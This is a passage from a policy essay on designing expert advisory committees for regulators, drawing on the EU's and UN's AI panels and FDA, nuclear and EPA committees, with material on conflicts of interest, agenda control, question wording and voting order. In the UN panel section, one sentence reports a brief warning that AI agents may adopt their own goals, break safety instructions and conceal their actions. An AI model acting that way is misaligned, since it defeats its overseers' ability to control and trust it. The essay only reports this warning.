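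The European Commission must publish the declarations, but its regulation does not require it to publish what it decided about them. A reader can learn that a member's laboratory received a grant without learning whether the AI Office thought it mattered. The FDA, by contrast, must publicly explain each waiver. The EU declarations also stay online only while the member serves. Research on FDA advisers' votes drew on more than a decade of records, so researchers who want to repeat it in Europe should save copies of the declarations before they are taken down.

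### How the rule fits the panel's members

The European Commission says that most of the panel's 60 members work in academia and the rest in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. It also mentions experience in frontier AI, technical auditing and industry. The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations together, but its summary does not give the number of members with each kind of tie. A member's type of employer helps show where Article 10 leaves the Commission with a decision to make, but it is not evidence of that person's integrity or of what they have declared.

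For university researchers, conflict decisions will mostly concern grants and computing from AI companies. Members have to declare support for "the research entity" they belong to, which could mean a laboratory of ten people or a university of several thousand. A company's grant to the member's own laboratory deserves attention, but a grant to the university's law faculty probably does not.

Independent evaluators are the hardest group to classify. Their organisation may be unable to work without a company's permission, yet a contract in the organisation's name falls outside the ban's literal wording. The Commission could ask whether the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the member's advice, and how much of the organisation's work would then stop.

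At **policy institutes**, the main issue is donors. The form covers support from non-profit bodies with an interest in the field, so a member should declare a grant from such a foundation, but nobody has to find out what the foundation owns.

Former AI laboratory staff can join the panel as soon as they leave the company and apply, even if they still hold its shares. They might now work at a university that takes no industry money, so counting industry ties by current employer would miss them. They may also be the only members who have seen firsthand how a company tests a model before release.

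### Whether to eliminate ties or balance them

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thought the Commission should accept no conflicts of interest. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter ICCL sent well before recruitment began, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They wrote that the Commission therefore could not manage conflicts and would have to avoid them. They suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

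They also gave a legal reason for a strict rule. In March 2024 the drug company D&A Pharma won a case against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency that depended on whether the agency's experts were objectively impartial. AI companies could bring similar challenges, even over an adviser's ties to a rival, so a strict rule protects the regulator as well as the public.

The letter is less convincing about how easy it would be to apply strict conflict rules. It quotes a US antitrust official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", then tells the Commission it will have no difficulty finding an excellent and impartial panel. Both could be true if Europe's publicly funded universities don't have this problem, but the letter does not show that.

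Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, observed in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses. He thought a panel could include such people if enough other members had no industry ties and the panel was impartial as a group. He especially wanted independent evaluators with direct experience of testing models, and younger researchers close to current development. A strict ban on industry ties would exclude many people in both groups.

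Their disagreement is partly about a fact the Commission could establish. Hundreds of people applied, and each had to submit a declaration, so the Commission could publish how many qualified applicants in each field had no industry support in the past five years. If the total were 200, the case for ICCL's rule would be strong. If only two of them were in cybersecurity, Zenner's approach would look unavoidable in that field.

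Balance across the panel also protects less against conflicts of interest than Zenner suggests, because a single task may go to a rapporteur and only two contributors. Suppose that 15 of the 60 members have a tie to a particular company. A team of three chosen at random would include at least one of them 59 per cent of the time, and two or three of them 15 per cent of the time. The Commission does not choose at random and can take conflicts into account, but it has to balance each team as well as the whole panel.

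### The dispute over the UN's panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that reviews research for governments, relies on disclosure but keeps most disclosures private. Because it does not advise a regulator, its members' ties to AI companies have less direct consequences than those of the EU panel's members.

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and members to keep disclosing them. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose. The resolution excludes UN employees and allows at most two members from the same organisation, but it does not exclude company staff. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists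 staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Article 10 would probably have kept all five off the EU panel. The UN chose from more than 2,600 applicants, so it presumably wanted some members with current industry experience.

Governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the UN scientific panel to write its own, including its conflict rules. The first public objection came when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

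In July, after the panel's preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised the issue of funding in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They noted that the report named its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not disclose amounts, conditions or members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also thought the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research of some prominent members, a possible intellectual rather than financial conflict.

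Donor money is hard to avoid, even for its critics. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, Ahmed's Byline Times investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

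That acknowledgement is not an admission of bias, because a disclosure system exists to find conflicts, and one that never found any would be suspicious. The UN states in its *FAQ* that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and that no one at the UN, including the secretariat, directs the panel's science or approves its findings. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal.

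It is also unclear which way the donors' interests would push. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, so an investor in OpenAI would probably have preferred something milder, while an investor in a rival might have welcomed it. A donor worried about AI risk might have liked it whatever shares they held. The FDA studies had a similarly puzzling result, in which advisers with money from a competitor were more likely to favour the drug under review.

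The UN's weakness was that outsiders could not check any of this. When Tucker and colleagues wrote, it had not published members' declarations, so outsiders could not tell which ties it already knew about or whether it had asked anyone to stand aside. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations and a standing committee that can order recusals. They also recommend pooling donations so that no single donor funds a particular piece of work.

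### Choosing among the rules

A ban works best for ties that are easy to identify and clearly serious, such as a current job at an AI company or a personal consulting contract with one. Extending the ban to every grant, computing donation and testing arrangement would reduce conflicts of interest on the panel, but would probably also leave it with fewer people who had recently tested a frontier model. The excluded experts could still give evidence to the panel in public.

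A cooling-off period keeps recent company employees from serving on the panel. The European Medicines Agency looks back at least three years. Under that rule, an AI researcher who left a company in late 2023 would only now be free to serve, and would have no inside knowledge of how it built today's models. One year seems a better compromise, though nobody has tested the figure. The rule should also apply after members leave the panel. Article 10 applies only during the term of office, and a member who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to treat it leniently now. Members have to report upcoming activities, but not jobs they merely hope to get. A ban of six months or a year on joining a company they had advised on would help.

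Requiring members to sell their shares is the most direct way to remove the conflict those shares create, and the committee keeps the members' expertise. But shareholders in private companies often cannot sell. A regulator could require members to sell as soon as the company's rules allow, and bar them from matters involving that company until they have. Ordinary index funds should be exempt, because otherwise hardly anyone with a pension could serve.

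When a panel is considering a warning about one named model, it can recuse members with ties to that model's developer. This works badly when the panel advises on how to test all models or where to set a legal threshold, because the advice affects every developer and anyone with a tie to one of them would have to sit out.

Recusal can also backfire. A qualified alert from the EU panel needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. If 15 members recused themselves because of ties to the company, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69 per cent. Each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against the alert, which would help the company. The rules of procedure should base the majority on the number of members eligible to vote.

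A cap on members with ties is more useful for general questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN have working groups write regular reports and an expert committee base the annual report on them. A regulator could adapt this structure by allowing a few industry-tied experts in each working group but none on the committee. That would retain access to current knowledge while leaving the final report to people without such ties. However, a cap needs a definition of a tie, and a crude one would treat a free software licence like a million-euro grant.

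A regulator that works like the EU's should apply the cap to its small teams. The rapporteur should have no tie to a company that the advice affects, and at most one of the two contributors should have one. If the regulator cannot fill a team within these limits, it could make an exception and publish the reason, as the FDA does with its waivers. Donors' investments alone probably do not justify excluding a member, but members could name their organisation's largest funders and any major AI holdings those funders have made public.

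## Deciding who sets the agenda and the questions

Even a committee of independent, well-chosen experts can have little influence if the regulator controls what it discusses. Without pressuring any member, the regulator can decline to call a meeting, choose a question that favours one answer, write the papers members read beforehand, or ask for advice too late to use it.

The FDA has all four powers for most products. It changed course on advisory meetings more than once in 2025 and 2026, so there is a recent public record of how it used those powers and who objected.

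### Whether the committee meets

Joseph Daval and colleagues counted 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees between 2010 and 2021. Craven (2023) reports in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* that the yearly number fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings that voted on whether to approve a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the share of approved drugs the FDA sent to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

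The fall does not prove that the FDA was avoiding scrutiny. Meetings take a lot of staff time, and a drug that closely resembles several others may not need one. Citeline's *For US FDA, Modernizing Advisory Committees Includes How Meetings Are Scheduled* reported that the agency was considering a policy on when to hold meetings, partly because of the workload. But when the agency decides alone and says little about its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it skipped a meeting for good reason or to avoid scrutiny.

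In early 2022, before he worked for the government, Martin Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" that the FDA had cleared COVID-19 boosters for 12- to 15-year-olds without consulting its vaccine committee. He became FDA commissioner in spring 2025. By that September, the FDA had held seven advisory committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same months a year earlier, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

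One cancelled meeting, planned for July 2025, concerned deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that also damages the heart. BioSpace's *Capricor Shares Rise as FDA Sets August Decision Date* reports that Nicole Verdun, the FDA's top regulator of cell and gene therapies, wanted the meeting, and that Vinay Prasad, a more senior official, cancelled it on his own authority. The agency pushed Verdun out in June and rejected the therapy in July.

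In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told two audiences that the agency "would like to get away" from advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. He said the meetings were a lot of work for companies and the FDA, and he thought them redundant now that the FDA was publishing its complete response letters, in which it tells companies why it has declined to approve their products. He wanted committees to take up general questions instead, such as what a trial of a Duchenne drug should measure.

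Former officials and academics told KFF Health News they disagreed. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, pointed out that a letter explains a decision the FDA has already made, while a committee meets before the decision is final. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said outside experts might think of questions that the company and the FDA had missed. The letters also cover only refusals, and the FDA's most criticised recent decision was to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

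Tidmarsh had a better case for general meetings. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future* reports that Robert Califf, President Biden's FDA commissioner, had also wanted committees to spend more time on topics that affect many products. One discussion of trial design can help a dozen companies before they spend money. But it will not reveal weaknesses in a particular company's data, and a regulator that holds only general meetings never has to hear experts disagree with it about a pending decision.

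Within days Tidmarsh said he had "never said" the FDA would abandon the panels. The health department said the agency would decide case by case, as BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reported. The FDA already had that choice, so the statement committed it to nothing. From July 2025 until 30 April 2026, no committee discussed a drug application, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, although the vaccine advisers met twice to choose strains for seasonal vaccines.

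FDA Commissioner Marty Makary held "expert panels" of scientists he had picked himself, many of whom shared his views. One met in July 2025 to discuss the boxed warning on hormone replacement therapy, which he wanted to remove. Diana Zuckerman, who attended, told KFF Health News that the FDA had called the event hastily and that the public had no chance to review the materials or comment. Federal regulations exempt a group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if its members give only individual advice, so a regulator can stage something that looks like an advisory meeting without the usual requirements for balanced membership, public notice and records.

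After Prasad and Makary left the FDA in spring 2026, Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, decided to restore the routine use of committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). In July the agency convened panels on several disputed products, including deramiocel. On 30 September the FDA (2026) called its committees a "cornerstone" of its process and began a national search for new members.

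Some of the restored meetings raised concerns about who sat on the panels. BioCentury found that seven members of the panel on peptides, a group of compounds popular with wellness clinics, had ties to peptide businesses. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. The committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members that month, and the FDA could wait until two days before a meeting to name the other participants, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. Twelve people voted on deramiocel, so the FDA probably chose at least eight of them for that meeting.

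Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December 2026, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that his replacement, Sara Brenner, is an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and a former FDA official. The FDA's present policy is to hold meetings, but it depends on the preferences of whoever leads the agency, and Brenner could end it as easily as Diamantas restored it.

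### How the wording changed a vote

On 17 September 2021, the FDA's vaccine committee voted on two questions about a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 167th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) records both questions and the results.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 16 and over | 65 and over |
| Decision sought | Approval | Emergency authorisation |
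| Evidence to consider | Data from one clinical trial | All available evidence, including that trial |
| Test | Do the data support approval? | Do known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks? |
| Vote | 2 yes, 16 no | 18 yes, 0 no |

All 16 members who had voted no therefore voted yes to the second question, without hearing any new data on the vaccine. Their two votes were consistent. Several had worried about heart inflammation, which was most common after the second dose in males aged 16 and 17, and that worry largely disappears for people over 65.

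The change in age group probably explains most of the shift, but the FDA also changed the evidence members could consider and the legal test, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. Some members had complained that there was little robust data on how well a booster worked against the Delta variant, which was as much a problem for older people. The first question confined members to the trial, while the second let them rely on the observational data from Israel that they had heard about that morning.

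The FDA's advisers would have appeared to reject boosters if the agency had stopped after the first vote, and to support them unanimously if it had asked only the second question. The agency deserves some credit for agreeing before the first vote that it could put a narrower question if the answer was no, as RAPS's *Comirnaty booster for limited population* reports. After the second vote, members again went beyond the wording and said the authorisation should include people with a high risk of exposure at work.

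The FDA was less flexible when the deramiocel meeting finally took place on 29 July 2026. The main measure in Capricor's trial was how well patients could use their arms, with heart function second. The FDA asked only whether there was substantial evidence that the therapy worked for heart disease, and the committee voted 9 to 3 that there was not. RARE Daily's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Effectiveness of Capricor's Duchenne Cell Therapy* (2026) reports Capricor's complaint that the panel considered a narrower use than the company had proposed and never formally weighed overall benefits against risks. Meglio's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Against Deramiocel for DMD Cardiomyopathy* (2026) reports that several of the nine said their vote reflected the narrow scope of the question.

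A majority might still have voted no on a broader question. Members who voted no mostly objected that the results changed with the method of analysis, and the arm measurements also changed, though less. The FDA also had a legitimate reason for its wording, since "substantial evidence" of effectiveness is the legal standard it must apply. But the trial was designed to test the therapy's effect on patients' arms, and *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) notes that nobody asked the advisers directly about that effect, so the agency did not learn their view of it from the vote.

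A day later the same committee considered RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma, and this time the FDA's question reflected its doubts about the company's data. The maker, Replimune, had reported that tumours shrank in 33.6 per cent of patients. FDA staff questioned how the company had counted and put the figure at 15.7 per cent, with responses lasting about 14 months instead of 25. According to Rao, the question centred on whether the lower figures would be clinically meaningful, and members voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favour.

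Asking about the pessimistic figures made a yes vote easy to interpret, because anyone satisfied with 15.7 per cent would presumably be satisfied with 33.6. A no vote would have been much less informative, because members might have been rejecting the drug itself or only the FDA's estimate of how well it worked.

### Who writes the briefing papers

Advisers who meet a few times a year depend heavily on other people's summaries. In their briefing paper for the deramiocel meeting, FDA staff wrote that the trial had missed its main goals, though the company had announced seven months earlier that the trial had met them.

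The two statements relied on different versions of the statistical plan, which fixes in advance how researchers will analyse the results so that they cannot try several methods and report the most flattering. FDA staff used a version from July 2022 and found no significant difference between deramiocel and a placebo on the arm measure (p = 0.24; chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time). Capricor used a version it had finished in November 2025, on the day it unblinded the data. Under that version, deramiocel slowed the decline in arm function by 54 per cent (p = 0.03).

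Capricor called the 2022 version an unsigned, incomplete draft. At the meeting, its chief executive, Linda Marbán, compared the FDA to a professor marking an early draft of a term paper that the student had never handed in (Barrie, 2026, *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor's DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*). FDA reviewers replied that the later versions had changed how the company measured success without a convincing scientific reason, and that its analysis of heart function left out 23 of the 106 patients.

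Members heard both accounts, and most shared the FDA's concern. Janet Turk Wittes, a biostatistician on the panel, said the results depended on one or two people. The briefing paper made the choice of statistical plan the main subject of the meeting, though it did not determine the members' conclusion. According to Meglio, yes voters complained, among other things, that the FDA had concentrated on procedural and technical issues and had not fully evaluated the data.

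The FDA published the paper two days before the meeting, and Capricor's shares opened that morning about 70 per cent below their previous close, before anyone had voted. Few outsiders could have checked a dispute over four versions of a statistical plan in two days. Publishing the regulator's paper and the company's reply together, two weeks before the meeting, would give them a reasonable chance to check it. An equivalent dispute for an AI committee might be over which safety tests count, or whether a company changed its pass mark after seeing the results. Members would need both sets of figures and someone able to rerun them.

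### When the advice arrives

The committee discussed RP1 on 30 July 2026, three days before the FDA's decision deadline and after the agency had rejected the drug twice. The advice still seems to have made a difference. The FDA approved RP1 on 6 August, four days late, and put the response rate on the label at 24.2 per cent, well above the figure its staff had shown the committee. Rao thinks the committee and the patients who testified swayed the agency.

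Even so, members could not fix the trial's main weakness. Every patient had received RP1 together with another cancer drug, so nobody could be sure which drug had shrunk the tumours. An expert could have pointed this out when the company was designing the trial, but by 2026 the committee could only decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

The cancelled meeting on deramiocel might have helped, because it would have taken place in July 2025, about four months before Capricor settled its final statistical plan. It would have concerned an earlier trial, but members could have said which measure of heart function they trusted and how they wanted the company to treat missing data. Capricor might not have followed that advice. After the vote in 2026, the company sent the FDA two-year follow-up results and further analyses, and the agency extended its review to November.

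A regulator that wants useful advice should therefore consult its committee twice, first when it or a company is choosing the method and again before the decision. General meetings of the kind Tidmarsh and Califf favoured suit the first consultation but are a poor substitute for the second.

### Giving the committee some control

Compulsory referral, as with the ACRS's review of new reactors, prevents the regulator from avoiding a meeting. It does less to limit the regulator's control over how questions are worded, which papers the committee sees and when it sees them, and it covers only the types of case that legislators anticipated. The other remedies give the committee some power of its own, and existing committees differ a good deal in how much they have.

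| Committee | Can it start work without a request? |
|---|---|
| ACRS, until 2025 | Yes, on general safety issues or particular facilities |
| ACRS, under the rule due in February 2027 | General reviews only with the commissioners' approval |
| FDA committees | Not in practice, since the FDA calls meetings and drafts the questions |
| SAB | It can comment on proposed rules that the EPA must show it |
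| EU scientific panel | Yes, including warnings about dangerous models |

The ACRS had the broadest power of the American committees to set its own agenda. As of January 2025, the NRC's regulations let it review "specific generic matters or nuclear facility safety-related items" on its own initiative. Its 1979 proposal for numerical safety goals was this kind of work. The new rule would let the commissioners block such a review, including one that might embarrass them.

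The SAB's power depends on access to documents. Under a 1978 law, when the EPA sends a proposed rule under the main environmental statutes to other federal agencies for formal review, it must also make the proposal and the scientific information behind it available to the board. The board may then comment on whether the science is adequate. It does not need a question from the EPA, so the agency cannot restrict its comments by asking a narrow one. But the EPA sets the deadline for comments, and the board cannot comment when it has no members, as happened for months in 2025.

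A committee also needs its own staff. The ACRS has a separate office whose staff prepare and manage its budget and help schedule subcommittee topics, according to the NRC. They are still NRC employees, and the agency still supplies the money, but the people preparing a meeting are not the ones whose analysis is under review. An AI committee could manage with a small office. Two or three analysts who could rerun a company's evaluation, plus a budget line that the regulator could not cut mid-year, would make the committee less dependent on other people's summaries.

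The American experience of requiring a regulator to explain why it did not refer a case is discouraging. Since 2007, when the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, it has had to summarise its reasons in the approval letter. Referrals still fell to 6 per cent of approved drugs. The FDA can satisfy the requirement with a sentence saying that the application raised no difficult issues, and the drug has already been approved by the time the reasons appear. The duty would have more force if the regulator had to publish its reasons before deciding, name the largest uncertainty in the case, and give the committee perhaps ten working days to call the case in for review.

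Members should also be able to add to the agenda once a meeting is under way. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a government officer approves the agenda, so an American law would have to require the officer to accept any item within the committee's remit that, for example, a third of the members request. A third of the members could also put an extra question to the vote. Under that rule, four of the 12 voters at the deramiocel meeting could have asked for a separate vote on arm function, and the FDA would have had an answer instead of scattered remarks in a transcript.

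The regulator should keep the right to ask its own question, because it knows which decision it has to make and under what legal test. It could publish a draft of the question a few weeks ahead and let members and the company suggest changes. When a question covers several groups or uses, separate votes are usually better than one. The vaccine committee's two votes gave the FDA far more to base its decision on than either would have alone.

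### Would the committee drift or overload the regulator?

Regulators object that a committee free to choose its work will pursue whatever interests its members and leave agency staff to supply the documents. The objection has some basis. Critics complained that the first report of the UN's AI panel leaned towards its prominent members' own research, and the ACRS's reviews of the NRC's research programme have taken up staff time.

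Those research reviews were a regular duty, however, so they are weak evidence of what a committee does when it chooses its own work. The members' 130 days a year also limited the ACRS's freedom. Nine members have 1,170 days between them. If the law reserved a fifth of that for work the committee chose itself, the committee would have 234 days, enough for a few serious studies without neglecting the cases the regulator sends.

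The work that committee questions create for the regulator's staff needs a separate limit, because one short question can take weeks to answer. The law could entitle members to any existing document but leave new analysis to the committee's own staff unless the regulator agrees to do it. A regulator dealing with an emergency could request one postponement in writing.

To keep studies relevant to the regulator's work, a rule could require the committee to name the current or likely decision each study would inform, and to approve the study by majority vote. The rule should allow for decisions several years away, because otherwise it would exclude some good proposals. In 1979, for example, a sceptic might have said that numerical safety goals for nuclear plants had no bearing on any pending licence.

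The FDA's recent history is also a reason not to assume that the regulator will choose better. Within about 15 months, its leaders let meetings on drug applications lapse, called them redundant, denied planning to end them and then brought them back. The difficulty of the applications cannot have changed that much over that period. A committee that set the agenda for a few of its own meeting days could at least have kept examining some of the hard applications.

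## Discussing, voting and recording disagreement

A committee needs a way to turn its members' opinions into advice that a regulator can use. FDA committees vote on a set question. The ACRS agrees on a letter, to which dissenting members can attach signed comments. The EPA's SAB issues consensus reports, which a panel writes and the full board reviews before they go to the EPA's administrator.

| | FDA committee | ACRS | SAB |
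|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | A count of votes and a transcript | A letter with recommendations | A long written report |
| Who drafts it | Nobody, as there is no joint text | A lead member, then the whole committee | A panel, then the full board |
| Where disagreement appears | In each member's vote and spoken reasons | In signed additional comments | In passages on differing views, or individual comments |
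| Main risk | A bare yes or no hides conditions | Compromise wording hides disagreement | The advice arrives late |

### What each method records

A vote makes every member answer the same question, but a confident yes counts the same as a reluctant one. Zuckerman read the transcripts for 89 drugs and devices that FDA committees considered between 1998 and 2005. Members often criticised a product strongly but voted for it on the understanding that the FDA would attach conditions. The agency did not impose most of those conditions, but the votes that depended on them still counted in favour.

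ACRS letters have more room for qualifications. Under ACRS guidance, a lead member writes a first draft, alone or after collecting views from the subcommittee. Outside consultants can comment only at this stage. The full committee then works through the text until members agree on it.

ACRS's July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, supported the proposed new reactor licensing rules "at a high level" and added 15 numbered comments. One concerned the worst-case radiation estimate that would help decide how robust a new plant must be. The draft guidance covered a loss of cooling but did not make clear whether applicants must also consider a power surge in a reactor that fails to shut down. The committee wrote that such a surge could have much worse consequences in some very small reactors. A yes-or-no vote on the whole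 proposal would probably have passed, and this concern would have been recorded only in a transcript.

The letter shows less about what individual members thought. Only the chairman signed it, and nobody attached comments. All nine members may have agreed, or some may have accepted wording they thought too mild. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic theory, describes a model by Visser and Swank in which committee members want outsiders to think them competent. In the model, outsiders expect competent experts to agree, so members present a united front, and their wish to do so can distort the decision. A long consensus report carries the same risk. The SAB's second review can catch errors and unsupported conclusions, but reviewers who see only the agreed text may not know what the panel argued about.

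### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud, one after another, and usually explained their votes as they cast them. In 1999, five years before Vioxx left the market, a committee voted on whether there was enough evidence to approve it as a painkiller. The chairman called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The committee backed the drug unanimously.

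FDA advisory committee members have voted simultaneously since August 2007. The agency's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that early votes might sway later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing, especially in front of "a passionate public". A remark during the voting could also change how the remaining members understood the question. The guidance therefore puts all discussion before the vote. An official then reads each member's name and vote into the record, and members can explain their choice.

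Urfalino and Costa (2010) report in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that committee members at first voted by raising their hands together, and that the FDA introduced voting machines in 2009. They argue that separating the vote from the explanation mattered, as did the timing of the votes. A member who explained and voted at the same time could adjust the question while answering it, so the final count might combine answers to slightly different questions.

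### How much members followed each other

Economists call it herding when people set aside their own judgement because of what others have already chosen. Herding is hard to measure because experts who look at the same strong evidence will agree anyway. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the FDA's switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to distinguish herding from this kind of agreement. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to August 2014. Panelists voted sequentially on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on 438. Unanimous results fell from 48 per cent of questions under sequential voting to 29 per cent under simultaneous voting.

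They then built a statistical model in which each member forms a private view of the evidence, and some members also consider the votes cast before theirs. The simultaneous votes show how members behave when they cannot see each other's choices, and the exact order of the earlier, sequential votes shows how much seeing those choices changed their behavior. The seating plan determined that order, which had no visible connection with members' backgrounds, so the comparison is more trustworthy.

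About half of members gave weight to earlier votes, according to the model. About 9 per cent of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the previous ones. On a committee of 11, that is roughly one vote per question. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 per cent against 38 per cent), and patient representatives were the least likely. A regulator that fills many seats for a single meeting, as the FDA often does, should be especially careful about voting order.

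One changed vote in 11 would seldom reverse a result, but it can make a 10 to 1 vote unanimous. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of cases where approval and rejection were equally likely at the outset, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in online communities that vote publicly and in sequence, where later voters tended to defer. This exaggerated the margin, although the choices themselves proved sound on the outcomes the study could observe. An exaggerated margin still matters if officials "count votes", as Peter Lurie said of the FDA.

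Members can also herd toward the right answer. Newham and Midjord found that herding toward the wrong answer was rare but harmful enough to make simultaneous voting better on average. The advantage was greatest when members' information was poor, which is when a regulator most needs advice. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how members think, because the correct answers to the 813 questions are unknown.

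Voting in turn has the advantage of giving later voters more information, as *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) points out, but members can share that information in the discussion without revealing how they will vote. The same paper cites a finding by Ottaviani and Sorensen that appointing better experts can make herding worse, presumably because colleagues are more willing to follow them. A committee with one famous member therefore has a particular reason to vote simultaneously.

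### Did the new procedure improve the discussion?

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who expects to hear everyone else's vote and reasons has less need to question them beforehand. When members won't get that information during the vote, they have to ask for it during the discussion.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 FDA meetings and 1,091 votes from 1999 to 2016. After the change, members put more of their questions to each other (9.9 per cent, up from 8.0) and shared the speaking time more equally. The range of topics also widened, according to a program that measured how much the words in each transcript differed in meaning. That increase was statistically clear but small, averaging about 3 per cent along each dimension of the measure. Even so, the wider discussion accounted for about half of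 the fall in unanimous votes, and the rest of the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

Drugs that committees recommended in the later period also turned out better. Of the recommended drugs that the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from the earlier period later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. Among drugs first sold without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become stricter.

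In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan calls decisions made by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective", but 11 withdrawals are too few to support that claim. The difference in withdrawals was no longer statistically significant after the study adjusted for how long each drug had been on sale, although the difference in new boxed warnings was. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules in the same year. The results held when Chan and Markou looked only at the three years on either side of the change. Simultaneous voting takes very little to introduce, so this is enough evidence to adopt it, but not to promise fewer dangerous products.

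Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's panel for heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats placed them later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous voting. If they had simply followed the earlier speakers, they would have been in the majority. Perhaps the early speakers persuaded enough colleagues to form a majority, and the last speakers had less time to persuade anyone. A chair can vary the speaking order, or ask every member for a few written lines before the discussion begins.

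### The mathematics of majority judgement

Independence matters because of the Condorcet jury theorem. If members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets* (2021) adds the condition that members must not vote strategically.

Suppose that a committee has 11 members, each of whom is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when at least six members are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* members from 11, multiplied by 0.7 to the power *k* and by 0.3 to the power 11 − *k*. Adding up the results for *k* = 6 to 11 gives:

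0.132 + 0.220 + 0.257 + 0.200 + 0.093 + 0.020 = 0.92

The majority is therefore right about 92 per cent of the time, far more often than any one member.

Now suppose that half the time all 11 members make the same judgement, perhaps because they relied on the same flawed summary. In those cases the committee is no more accurate than one member, who is right 70 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then (0.5 × 0.92) + (0.5 × 0.70), or about 81 per cent.

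| Committee | Chance that the majority is right |
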